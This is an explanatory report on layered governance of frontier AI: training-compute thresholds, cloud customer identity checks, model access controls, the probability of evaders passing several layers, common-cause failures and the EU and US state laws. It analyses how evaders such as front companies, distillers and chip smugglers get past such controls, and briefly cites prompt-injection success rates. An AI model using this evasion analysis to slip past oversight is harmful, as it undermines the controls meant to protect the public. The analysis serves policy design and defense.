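# Layered governance of frontier AI: training-compute thresholds, cloud customer checks and limits on model access

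## At which points can frontier AI be controlled?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Building one takes an enormous amount of computing power, or "compute", and serving it to millions of users takes much more. Governments and AI companies have used their dependence on compute to influence who builds these models, who can run them and for what purposes. They can intervene at several points, from the manufacture of chips to the answers users receive. A control at any one of these points is a layer, and layered governance combines several of them.

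Three layers of control recur in law and company practice. A training-compute threshold is an amount of computation above which the law places duties on a model's developer, such as notifying the government about the model. A know-your-customer (KYC) check requires a company that rents out computing power to identify a customer, its owners and its intended use of the service. Access controls are a model provider's limits on who may query the finished model, how much, and for what.

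### From chips to answers

The supply chain for frontier AI starts with hardware. Nvidia, the best-known designer of AI chips, has them manufactured by the Taiwanese company TSMC, which depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A chip designer knows its direct buyers, but normally doesn't know who has the chips after a resale or what they are used to compute.

Most of the chips end up in data centers belonging to a handful of firms. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), while Google DeepMind uses its parent company's chips. The cloud companies that supply OpenAI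 and Anthropic know which account rented how many chips and for how long, but they don't automatically know what the chips are doing. Most data centers host AI work alongside other work, and Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that telling the two apart would require monitoring that raises privacy concerns.

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training is the stage at which developers expose the model to data and adjust these numbers until its predictions improve. A language model usually predicts the next word of a text. The standard measure of the work done in training is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying 1.5 by 2.25. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* compares the total number of FLOP to the distance a car has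 traveled, as opposed to its speed. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy roughly 10,000 such chips for a year, and somewhat more in practice, because chips rarely sustain their rated speed.

The developer sees everything at this stage, including the data, the code and the early test results, while outsiders see little. The final training run is also only part of the work. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs.

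Training produces a file of weights. The developer can keep the file on its own servers or publish it as an open-weight model, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run, as Meta did with its Llama models. A thief can also take the file. Control works differently after training because copying the file costs almost nothing and running the model takes far less hardware than training it did. Sastry and colleagues estimate that it takes perhaps a few dozen chips. Nobody can reliably say where all the copies of a published model are.

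Inference is the running of a finished model, as when ChatGPT computes a reply to a question. A single reply takes far less compute than a training run, but the total across all replies is large. OpenAI's fleet drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for some 1.5 million American homes, and Epoch AI reports that the company split its compute that year roughly evenly between inference and research and development. A provider that keeps the weights on its own servers can see the account, the question and the answer, and can refuse to respond. The original developer sees none of this when a user runs an open-weight model on a private machine.

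Inference can also produce training data. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. For example, a company could send a rival's model a million programming questions, save the answers, and train its own model to imitate them. The rival can see the questions but not how the company uses the answers.

### Why compute looks governable

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or skilled people because it has four properties that these other ingredients of AI mostly lack.

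Frontier training is detectable because it takes thousands of chips in one place, and that place is hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips needs more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. In 2023, only about 140 data centers in the world were in the largest class of power capacity, above 100 megawatts. An owner could still hide chips underground or inside another industrial facility, and developers may learn to spread training across many smaller sites. Finding a data center also does not reveal which models are inside it.

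Computing hardware is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, by unplugging it if necessary. A chip busy with one customer's job is also unavailable for another's. Information lacks these properties, and when the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s, it failed. Theft of model weights is also harder to reverse than the hijacking of chips, because a hacker loses the chips once their owner notices but keeps the copied weights.

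An inspector can quantify computing power, unlike talent, by counting chips and looking up their speed. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) combines different chips into one total by dividing each chip's peak rate by that of an H100, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100s. This total measures a fleet's speed, which limits how much computation a training run can use in a given time but doesn't show how much a particular run used.

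Lastly, few companies can make the hardware. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reports that many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three manufacturers, while each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate limits on nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59. This concentration is the property most vulnerable to change. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data center graphics processors above 90%, but that figure leaves out the chips that cloud companies design for themselves. Epoch AI now counts chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei to cover the vast majority of the world's AI computing power. Huawei is Chinese, so American limits on Nvidia's sales can't restrict what Huawei makes.

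The case seems sound for chips, but it applies less the further a model gets from the data center. Counting chips is also a poor way to find the projects that matter. Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI compute had been sold by the end of 2025, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million. Google and Meta also had large numbers of chips, but much of the remaining compute was used for something other than frontier development.

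Governments regulate the harmful uses of most products, but Sastry and colleagues give two reasons to control AI hardware as well. First, once copies of a model exist, it is difficult to find them all. Second, the harm can be far out of proportion to the use. One person who gets a model to design a dangerous pathogen can share the design with the world, and a model could cause damage inside the company that built it before any customer uses it. Both reasons apply only to models that pose severe dangers, and rules on use would be enough for a chatbot that gives bad tax advice.

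### Executive Order 14110

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the first instrument to combine a compute threshold with duties on cloud companies. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* calls it the first living example of a compute threshold. Before the order, the US government typically learned of a new frontier model when the public did.

The first half concerned developers. The Commerce Department was to require reports from any company developing a model with more than 10^26 operations of training compute, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA (Federal Register, 2023). The company had to report its training plans, how it protected the training process and the weights, who held the weights, and how the model did in red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behavior. Owners of computing clusters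 also had to report if a cluster had fast links between machines in a single data center and a theoretical capacity of more than 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days. The order was aimed at future models. In February 2024, by Sastry and colleagues' account, no publicly known model had crossed the general threshold, and one appeared to have crossed the biological one.

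The second half concerned cloud companies and was narrower and less direct. It told the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring American providers to report any foreign customer that used their machines to train a large model, and to make their foreign resellers verify customers' identities. The interim definition of a large model used the same two numbers, 10^26 operations on a cluster capable of 10^20 per second. The cloud duties did not cover American customers, though an American customer could still have to report its own training run as a developer.

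In principle, the two halves could check each other. A developer that did not report a large training run might still appear in a cloud company's report, at least if the developer was foreign. But there was little chance for this to happen before President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule for quarterly reports from developers and cluster owners only in September 2024, and *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, an entry in AGORA, a tracker of AI laws, still listed it as a proposal that November.

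Some parts of Biden's order outlasted it. Trump had already directed the Commerce Department to write rules for checking foreign cloud customers, in Executive Order 13984 of January 19, 2021, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) explains. A rule to carry out both orders was proposed in 2024, but Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* shows no movement on it since April of that year. The European Union's AI Act still uses a compute threshold, set at 10^25 operations.

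The federal measures for developers that followed were mostly voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI give a government standards agency access to major new models before and after release. It also describes Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, which asks developers to let the government examine certain models for 30 days before they go to other trusted partners. Developers may decline. The order selects models by their ability in cyber operations, measured by a classified benchmark, and training compute is not a stated criterion. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the administration also required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, which is a control on the finished model and not on its training.

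### What the layers are for

People often support the same layer for different purposes. There are at least four such purposes, and a layer that serves one may do nothing for another.

The first is catching accidents, in which a model turns out to have abilities or aims that its developer did not intend. A threshold that triggers testing and reporting helps because someone other than the developer then examines the model, possibly before release. Identity checks on cloud customers add almost nothing, since the identity of a developer like Anthropic is already known.

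Stopping misuse is a different task because the danger comes from the user. Access controls address it most directly, since the provider can refuse a request for help with a weapon or close the account. Biden defended the duties on cloud providers on similar grounds, telling Congress in a message printed by the U.S. House of Representatives that they responded to a national emergency over malicious cyber activity. A training-compute threshold affects misuse only indirectly, by prompting a developer to look for dangerous abilities and put safeguards on them.

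Governments also want to deny AI capability to rivals. The American export controls on advanced chips serve this aim, as does the rule on remote access to such chips that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), issued in November. A domestic reporting duty is irrelevant to this aim, but controls on model access help because a rival that distills an American model gains some of its ability without having the chips that trained it.

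Finally, some people want to slow AI development as a whole. Sastry and colleagues list changing the overall pace of AI progress among the possible uses of compute policy, though they say they differ widely on which uses are desirable. None of the three layers slows overall development by default. A developer can keep training once it has filed its report, and a customer that passes an identity check gets its chips. Slowing everyone would require a cap on compute or a power to refuse permission. Export controls, if they work, slow the country they target, but some critics fear that cutting China off from foreign chips will speed up its efforts to make its own in the long run.

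## Why would several controls be harder to get around than one?

Several controls are harder to get around than one mainly because someone must get past all of them, and the odds of doing so shrink with each control. Engineers call this old principle defense in depth. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that everyone recommends layers but nobody says how much a layer helps. That depends as much on why the layer fails and whether there is a way around it as on how often it fails.

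### Three layers on one route

A company might want to distill an American model into a large model of its own without the US government finding out. It would have to collect millions of answers despite the provider's access controls, rent chips from a cloud company that checks its customers, and train past a compute threshold without filing a report. The plan would work only if the company got past all three controls.

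Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each layer fails 30% of the time. Suppose also that the failures are independent, meaning that getting past one layer makes the company neither more nor less likely to get past the next. The chance of getting past all three is then:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

So three layers let through 2.7% of such companies, compared with 30% for one layer. Combining three mediocre controls is therefore useful when nobody knows how to build a single control that is as effective.

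Some industries set safety targets that a single safeguard could hardly meet. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that in American aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In theory, stacking safeguards can produce failure rates that low. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the techniques fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases.

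Multiplying the layers' miss rates gives the chance of evasion only if each layer can stop the evader by itself. Compute thresholds don't always work that way. Koessler and colleagues recommend them as an initial filter, which picks out models for closer scrutiny. A dangerous model that falls below the threshold is never tested. If the threshold misses 30% of dangerous models, and the tests miss 30% of those they examine, then 51% get through (1 − 0.7 × 0.7). Testing every model would let only 30% through, but it would cost too much, which is why the filter is used.

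### When one weakness defeats several layers

It is a strong assumption that the controls fail independently. A convincing front company, for example, might fool both the cloud company and the model provider. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one weakness defeats several layers at once.

Suppose that a common cause defeats all three layers 10% of the time, while each layer still fails 30% of the time overall. (These figures are invented too.) In the other 90% of cases the layers fail independently, each with some probability q. The overall rate for each layer fixes q:

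0.1 + 0.9 × q = 0.3, so q = 0.2 / 0.9 ≈ 0.222

All three layers fail either because of the common cause or by three separate failures:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.222^3 ≈ 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11

About 11% of evaders now get through, four times as many as before. An inspector who tested each layer separately would miss the increase, because each layer still fails 30% of the time.

Adding more layers hardly helps. With ten layers, the share that gets through falls from 11% to just over 10%, and it can never go below the 10% that the common cause accounts for. Reducing the common cause from 10% to 1% would cut the share from 11% to about 3.5%, even if each layer still failed 30% of the time. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes layered safeguards for generative AI, contains a bound of the same form. Under it, a system can't be certified to a failure rate lower than that of the common cause, and the paper describes independence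 as "an engineering aspiration, not a default fact".

Layers can also fail together without sharing a defect, because some evaders are more skilled than others. Suppose half of evaders are amateurs, who get past any given layer 10% of the time, and half are experts, who get past it 50% of the time. The average is still 30%, but even if the layers are independent for each group, three layers now let through 6.3% of evaders, rather than the 2.7% they would if everyone had a 30% chance at each layer. About 99% of those who get through are experts. Extra layers are therefore good at keeping amateurs out, but the evaders governments worry about most are probably experts.

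The software researchers Eckhardt and Lee worked out the general rule, which Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies to AI systems that check each other's code. For two layers, it is:

chance that both fail = (average failure rate of A × average failure rate of B) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two layers tend to be weak against the same evaders. It is zero if the layers are independent, positive if the same evaders tend to get past both, and negative if one layer tends to be strong where the other is weak. For example, if one layer fails 50% of the time against spies and 10% against criminals, and the other does the reverse, each fails 30% of the time against an even mix. Together they let through 5%, compared with 9% for two independent layers with the same 30% failure rate. Littlewood and Miller showed that deliberate diversity of this kind can beat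 independence, at least in principle.

### What engineers have found

The best-known picture of layered safety comes from the psychologist James Reason. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) describes each defense as a slice of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, shutting and moving. An accident happens when the holes in many slices momentarily line up. Some holes come from what people on the spot do wrong, which Reason calls active failures. Others come from latent conditions, such as understaffing or alarms that nobody trusts, which designers and managers create and which may lie dormant for years.

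A single latent condition can create gaps in several layers of defence, and so can a single group of people. Reason mentions that the operators at Chernobyl switched off successive safety systems before the explosion. Adding another system that they could switch off might not have changed much.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) criticizes the Swiss cheese model for assuming that failure is random, when risk depends on how a system is built. This is a little unfair to Reason, who wrote that mishaps are "far from being random" and fall into recurrent patterns. But the image of holes lining up does suggest bad luck. Reason was writing about hospital accidents, which nobody was trying to cause, whereas someone evading AI controls looks for holes that already line up and needs to find them only once.

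Software has given researchers an unusual chance to measure whether failures are independent. In N-version programming, several people write separate programs to the same specification, and the computer takes the majority answer. Engineers borrowed the idea from hardware, where a spare part helps because two parts rarely wear out at once. Design faults don't come from wear, and *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that the success of spare parts doesn't automatically carry over to such faults.

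Knight and Leveson tested this in an experiment described in a 1986 journal paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 test cases before it counted as finished. Virginia students produced nine programs and Irvine students produced 18. In 1984 the researchers ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

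The programs were individually reliable, with six never failing and the worst right 99% of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 126 times, but this happened 1,255 times. On two cases, eight programs failed together. Habits picked up at one university couldn't explain the shared faults the researchers examined, since all of those faults involved programs from both universities.

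The programmers had made the same mistakes in the same hard places. Four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles themselves, which is true in mathematics but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero.

The experiment's data show that redundancy still helped, although people usually cite the experiment as evidence against it. Going by the published counts, a program picked at random failed on about 700 cases in a million, and two programs picked at random both failed on about 13. If failures had been independent, both would have failed on fewer than one, so the assumption of independence was badly wrong. Even so, adding a second program reduced the failures that nobody would catch by a factor of more than 50.

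Knight and Leveson acknowledged the experiment's limits. It covered one problem, the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long, and most of the students had little work experience. However, the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Some advocates of N-version programming attacked the work. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. A follow-up by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to prevent such shared failures.

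*Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) explains that the question has come back because AI has made it easy to write many versions of a program. Ghanem cites two repetitions of the experiment in 2026 that used AI coding agents instead of students. In both, the agents' programs often failed together.

Much like the students, companies that run separate checks on their customers don't coordinate their mistakes, but they face the same hard cases. Measuring how often their failures coincide would be difficult, because no government can test its controls on a million known evaders. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that even in software, experiments can't establish that failures are independent when they have to be extremely rare.

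### What happens if the evader tries again?

A 2.7% chance of success sounds small, but it is the chance for one attempt. If an evader can make n independent attempts, each with a probability p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 2.7%, an attacker has a 24% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and about a 94% chance in 100. A control that stops most single requests can therefore give almost no protection against a program that keeps sending them. This is one reason to be careful with figures for how well AI safeguards work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) collects developers' own results for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions for a model to follow, and counts the attacks that succeed within ten attempts. The success rate fell across major models released between May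 2024 and August 2025 but remained fairly high.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Repeating a hopeless plan 100 times helps an evader less than the formula suggests, and learning from each failure helps more. Evasion is also easier when the evader keeps its progress after a failure. For example, a company that has collected answers from a rival's model still has them if a cloud company turns it away. An evader that has to start over after every failure needs 37 complete attempts on average to get past the three layers, but one that can work on one layer at a time and keep its progress needs about ten tries in all.

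The best response to repeated attempts is to make a failed one costly. Suppose that after each failure the evader faces some chance, d, that the authorities or the provider will catch it and shut it out for good. If it otherwise keeps trying forever, its chance of eventual success is p / (p + d × (1 − p)). With p at 2.7%, this gives:

| Chance of exclusion after each failed attempt | Chance of eventual success |
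|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 74% |
| 10% | 22% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 100% | 2.7% |

The layers are the same in every row. If a control only turns evaders away, one who keeps trying eventually gets through, but even unreliable detection changes the result a great deal.

AI companies often close accounts that they find engaging in criminal activity, according to Bengio and colleagues, but this keeps the owner out only if they can't open a new account under another name. Identity checks can therefore make the other layers effective, in addition to catching some evaders directly.

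### Other ways in

So far the evader has had to pass every layer. But controls often stand on different routes to the same goal. A company that wants a capable model could train one, copy a rival's through its answers, or steal the weights. If one layer guards each of these three routes, and each fails 30% of the time independently, an evader who can try all three fails only if every layer holds:

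1 − 0.7^3 = 0.657

With each layer guarding a separate route, about 66% of those who try succeed, compared with 2.7% when everyone had to get past all three. Each layer works as well as before, and without them everyone would succeed. But each route is now protected only by its own layer. If one route has no layer, such as an open-weight model that anyone can download, the controls on the other routes don't stop anyone for whom that model is good enough.

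Most real arrangements combine successive layers with alternative routes. Suppose one route has two layers and another has one, and each layer again fails 30% of the time. About 36% of evaders who can try both routes get through. Adding a layer to the two-layer route lowers this only to 32%, while adding it to the one-layer route lowers it to 17%. Governments may still prefer to strengthen the controls they already have, because the law and the staff are in place.

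These probabilities are calculated as if evaders tried every route regardless of expense. It is often more realistic to assume that they choose the cheapest open route. The cost of evasion is then the total cost of the obstacles along that route.

An added control makes evasion more expensive only if it raises the price of the cheapest open route, and only until another route becomes cheaper. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company could get what it wants by three routes, costing $4 million, $10 million and $20 million. A control that adds $50 million to the most expensive route leaves the price of evasion at $4 million. One that adds $3 million to the cheapest route raises it to $7 million. Adding $50 million to the cheapest route raises it only to $10 million, because the company switches to the $10 million route.

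On this view, controls can be useful even if they leak. If the company's goal is worth $8 million to it, raising the price of evasion to $10 million will deter the company, even though a determined buyer could still get through. Delay and the risk of prison are also deterrents. By the same reasoning, controls will stop few evaders for whom a frontier model is worth billions, such as a rival government.

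There is evidence that evaders change routes. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) draws on the work of Sastry and colleagues, who expect those cut off from advanced chips to smuggle them, rent them through the cloud or make do with chips that the rules don't cover. American prosecutors broke up one network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The case shows that some buyers paid the higher price, but it can't show how many gave up.

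Gomes goes further, arguing that restrictions can make matters worse by pushing people from services that somebody can audit to places where nobody can. If a customer evades the controls by leaving an American cloud for an offshore provider, they pay a little more, and the American government loses some information about what they are doing. This effect is real, though its size is unclear, and the simple model leaves it out.

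### Layers in AI policy

The most prominent case for layering AI controls is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to produce. Bengio and colleagues define defense in depth as "multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence", such that if one fails, others will still work. They compare it with vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which fully prevents infection but which together reduce it substantially. Their layers include controls outside the AI model, such as limits on the materials for a biological attack. An earlier update, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), found that developers were already adopting the approach.

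The 2026 edition makes no policy recommendations, and says only that defense in depth may be necessary because individual safeguards are unreliable. Its definition of defense in depth requires the safeguards to be independent. The arithmetic assumes the same, but the programs written by Knight and Leveson's students did not fail independently. The edition also acknowledges limited evidence on how well safeguards work in real use.

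Others apply the idea to governments and compute. Belfield proposes a training-compute threshold and reports on large data centers and foreign cloud jobs, and suggests letting only participating developers have the latest chips. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues for several partly independent centers of control, each with its own means of intervening, because no single organization controls the whole chain from the model to its use. Gomes matches five threats from open-weight models with hardware controls, software controls, institutional rules and legal liability, and concludes that none of the four is enough for every threat.

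*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes perhaps the most demanding version of layered controls, with six ways for countries to check each other's compliance with AI agreements: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. Each could verify compliance by itself if fully developed, so the layers could substitute for each other. They also differ a great deal. A flaw in a chip, for example, has no obvious connection to whether an engineer will report a violation. These differences are a better reason to expect the layers to fail independently than having different organizations in charge. However, much of the technology doesn't exist yet, and the researchers warn that a poor combination of mechanisms could create new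 vulnerabilities.

The main objection is that weak layers create false confidence. Officials who know that a second check follows may do the first one carelessly, and a government with three controls may see no need to make any of them good. Something similar happened in software, where Knight and Leveson describe claims that each program in an N-version system could be less reliable than a program running alone, because voting would make up the difference. Someone even suggested buying the programs by mail order from hobbyists. Ghanem cites a controlled study in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. The study concerned programmers, not regulators, but the danger is similar.

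Carelessness does more damage when the layers tend to fail together. If three independent layers each became careless and failed 66% of the time instead of 30%, together they would still let through slightly fewer evaders than one careful layer that fails 30% of the time. But if each of the three fails 60% of the time, and half of those failures come from a common cause that makes all three fail at once, about 36% of evaders get through, more than with the one careful layer.

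Knight and Leveson advised against assuming that versions fail independently when calculating a system's reliability. If the corrected figure is too low, they suggested using more versions rather than abandoning redundancy. They also noted that hardware designers look for ways parts could fail together and then change the design. Dung and Mai give similar advice for AI. They compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe and found that many would fail in the same conditions, so they recommend more research into techniques that fail differently, often even if these fail more frequently. On that advice, a government choosing its next control should ask which evaders get past its existing ones and look for a control that would stop them.

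## How does a training-compute threshold work?

Developers normally determine for themselves whether their model exceeds a training-compute threshold, so the rule depends on a calculation they can do early and someone else could repeat.

### Counting the operations

There are two common ways to estimate training compute. One starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

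A token is a chunk of text, usually a little shorter than an English word. To predict the next token, the computer uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or two FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much computation, or four FLOP, for a total of six FLOP per parameter for each token. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, in which case the formula includes only the parameters in use.

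Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is a good example because Meta disclosed so much about it. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Meta reported using about 30.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which have a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, at a utilization of around 40%:

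(3.08 × 10^7 × 3,600 seconds) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The second answer is about 16% higher, perhaps because some of the chip-hours went to restarts and other work that the first formula ignores. The gap makes no legal difference here, since both are well above 10^25 and well below 10^26. Heim and Koessler think the exact method generally isn't critical, because the compute used for the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year.

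Training compute is harder for outsiders to estimate when a developer discloses nothing. In those cases, Epoch AI estimates it from the model's scores on standard tests. When Epoch AI tried this on models whose compute it already knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European Union's threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, below the threshold.

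A bigger difficulty is deciding which computation to include. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that there is no agreed standard. Most estimates count only the final run of pre-training, the long stage in which a model learns from the bulk of its data. The EU also counts later stages, such as fine-tuning on specialized data, and the computation used to generate artificial training data.

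Heim and Koessler would leave fine-tuning out of the compute total. They found that it usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and many companies may fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so someone would have to keep recalculating the total. But they also cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be equivalent to as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Their 1% figure is from 2024, and developers have since put far more compute into the later stages of training, so the EU's broader count now looks like the better choice.

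### Why use compute at all?

Regulators would rather know about a dangerous model before it exists. A developer can estimate the compute before training starts because it has already chosen the size of the model, the amount of data and the number of chips. It can't test the model until training has produced a working version, and it can't count the users until after release.

Compute is also a reasonable guide to what a model will be able to do. Researchers have found that a model's prediction errors fall predictably as training compute rises, a pattern described by scaling laws. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, whose early versions could barely do arithmetic until the ability seemed to appear suddenly at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. A regulator can therefore use compute to decide when to examine a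 model closely, but not to predict what the tests will find.

This is roughly Heim and Koessler's position. They call training compute an imperfect proxy for risk, since some models trained with a lot of compute are harmless and some trained with little are dangerous. They therefore want regulators to use it as a first filter. A developer whose model crosses the threshold should have to notify the government and test the model, and the results should determine which safeguards it needs. They would accept some precautions based on compute alone, if the developer could drop any that proved unnecessary.

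They also argue that the threshold is hard to evade, because a developer that cuts its compute to stay under it will usually end up with a weaker model. They add that it spares small companies, since only well-funded developers can afford huge training runs. Both arguments have weakened, because better algorithms and cheaper chips keep lowering the cost of training a model with a given ability.

Regulators could move the threshold, but it isn't clear whether they should raise or lower it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since they let a developer build a more dangerous model with the same compute. But as computing gets cheaper, more small companies cross a fixed threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler would also raise it if models just above it turned out to pose little risk.

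Others would rely less on compute. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, accepts compute as a workable proxy but wants definitions that change over time and focus on capabilities. Capability tests are a better guide to danger, but regulators would still need a filter to decide which models to test. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to regulate the large companies that build the most powerful models, regardless of each model's features. American regulators often take this approach in finance and insurance. The proposal's rationale is that rules tied to a model's features go out of date quickly and are hard to update.

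### The European Union's presumption

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model, exceptionally, poses no such risk, but the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

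Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the machines they run on from attack. The Commission can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained that power in August 2026.

The Commission published guidelines on the calculation in July 2025. They allow developers to estimate compute from either the model or the hardware, with an error of up to 30%. Developers should make the estimate before the main training run begins. The guidelines also use a much lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as a sign that a model is general-purpose, a status that brings lighter duties such as documentation.

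They also deal with companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company generally takes on a developer's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, far more than an ordinary business would use to adapt a model. But the limit rises with the original model's training compute. A company could use 3 × 10^26 FLOP, 30 times the EU's threshold, to modify a model that took 10^27 FLOP to train, and still be under a third. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a fixed limit instead, treating a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP as a new covered model.

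The Commission relies on developers to calculate their models' training compute. Its AI Office can check a figure by demanding documents and running its own evaluations, but it first needs a reason to doubt the figure.

### Three American states

California, New York and Illinois set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. California's law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Center Forward (2026). The governor of Illinois signed that state's law in July, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives its effective date as January 1, 2027, the same day New York's law takes effect. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the laws cover any developer whose models people in those states can use, which means practically every major developer in the world.

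All three laws combine a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. A company that trains a model above the compute threshold is a "frontier developer" and has to report critical safety incidents. If it also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and handles catastrophic risks. The laws mostly require developers to disclose their safety practices and let them decide what those practices should be.

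| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-compute threshold | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Revenue test for the heavier duties | None | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | No | From 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of revenue or €15 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

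The state deadlines come from Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), which adds that developers in Illinois have only 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) sets out the penalties in Illinois and New York, where the higher figure is for repeat violations.

The state penalties are small for the companies concerned. A developer with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $3 million for a repeat violation in Illinois, compared with up to $300 million in the EU. Only the states' attorneys general can seek the state penalties, although Wilson Sonsini notes that California also lets employees sue if their employer retaliates against them for raising concerns. For a large developer, the embarrassment of breaking a published promise may matter more than the fine.

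The audits in Illinois are the strongest check in any of the three laws. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes them as a significant new obligation with no equivalent in the other two states. But the auditor examines whether a large frontier developer has complied with the rules on its framework. A company that wrongly estimates its training run at 9 × 10^25 FLOP doesn't count as a frontier developer, so it has no auditor to correct the mistake.

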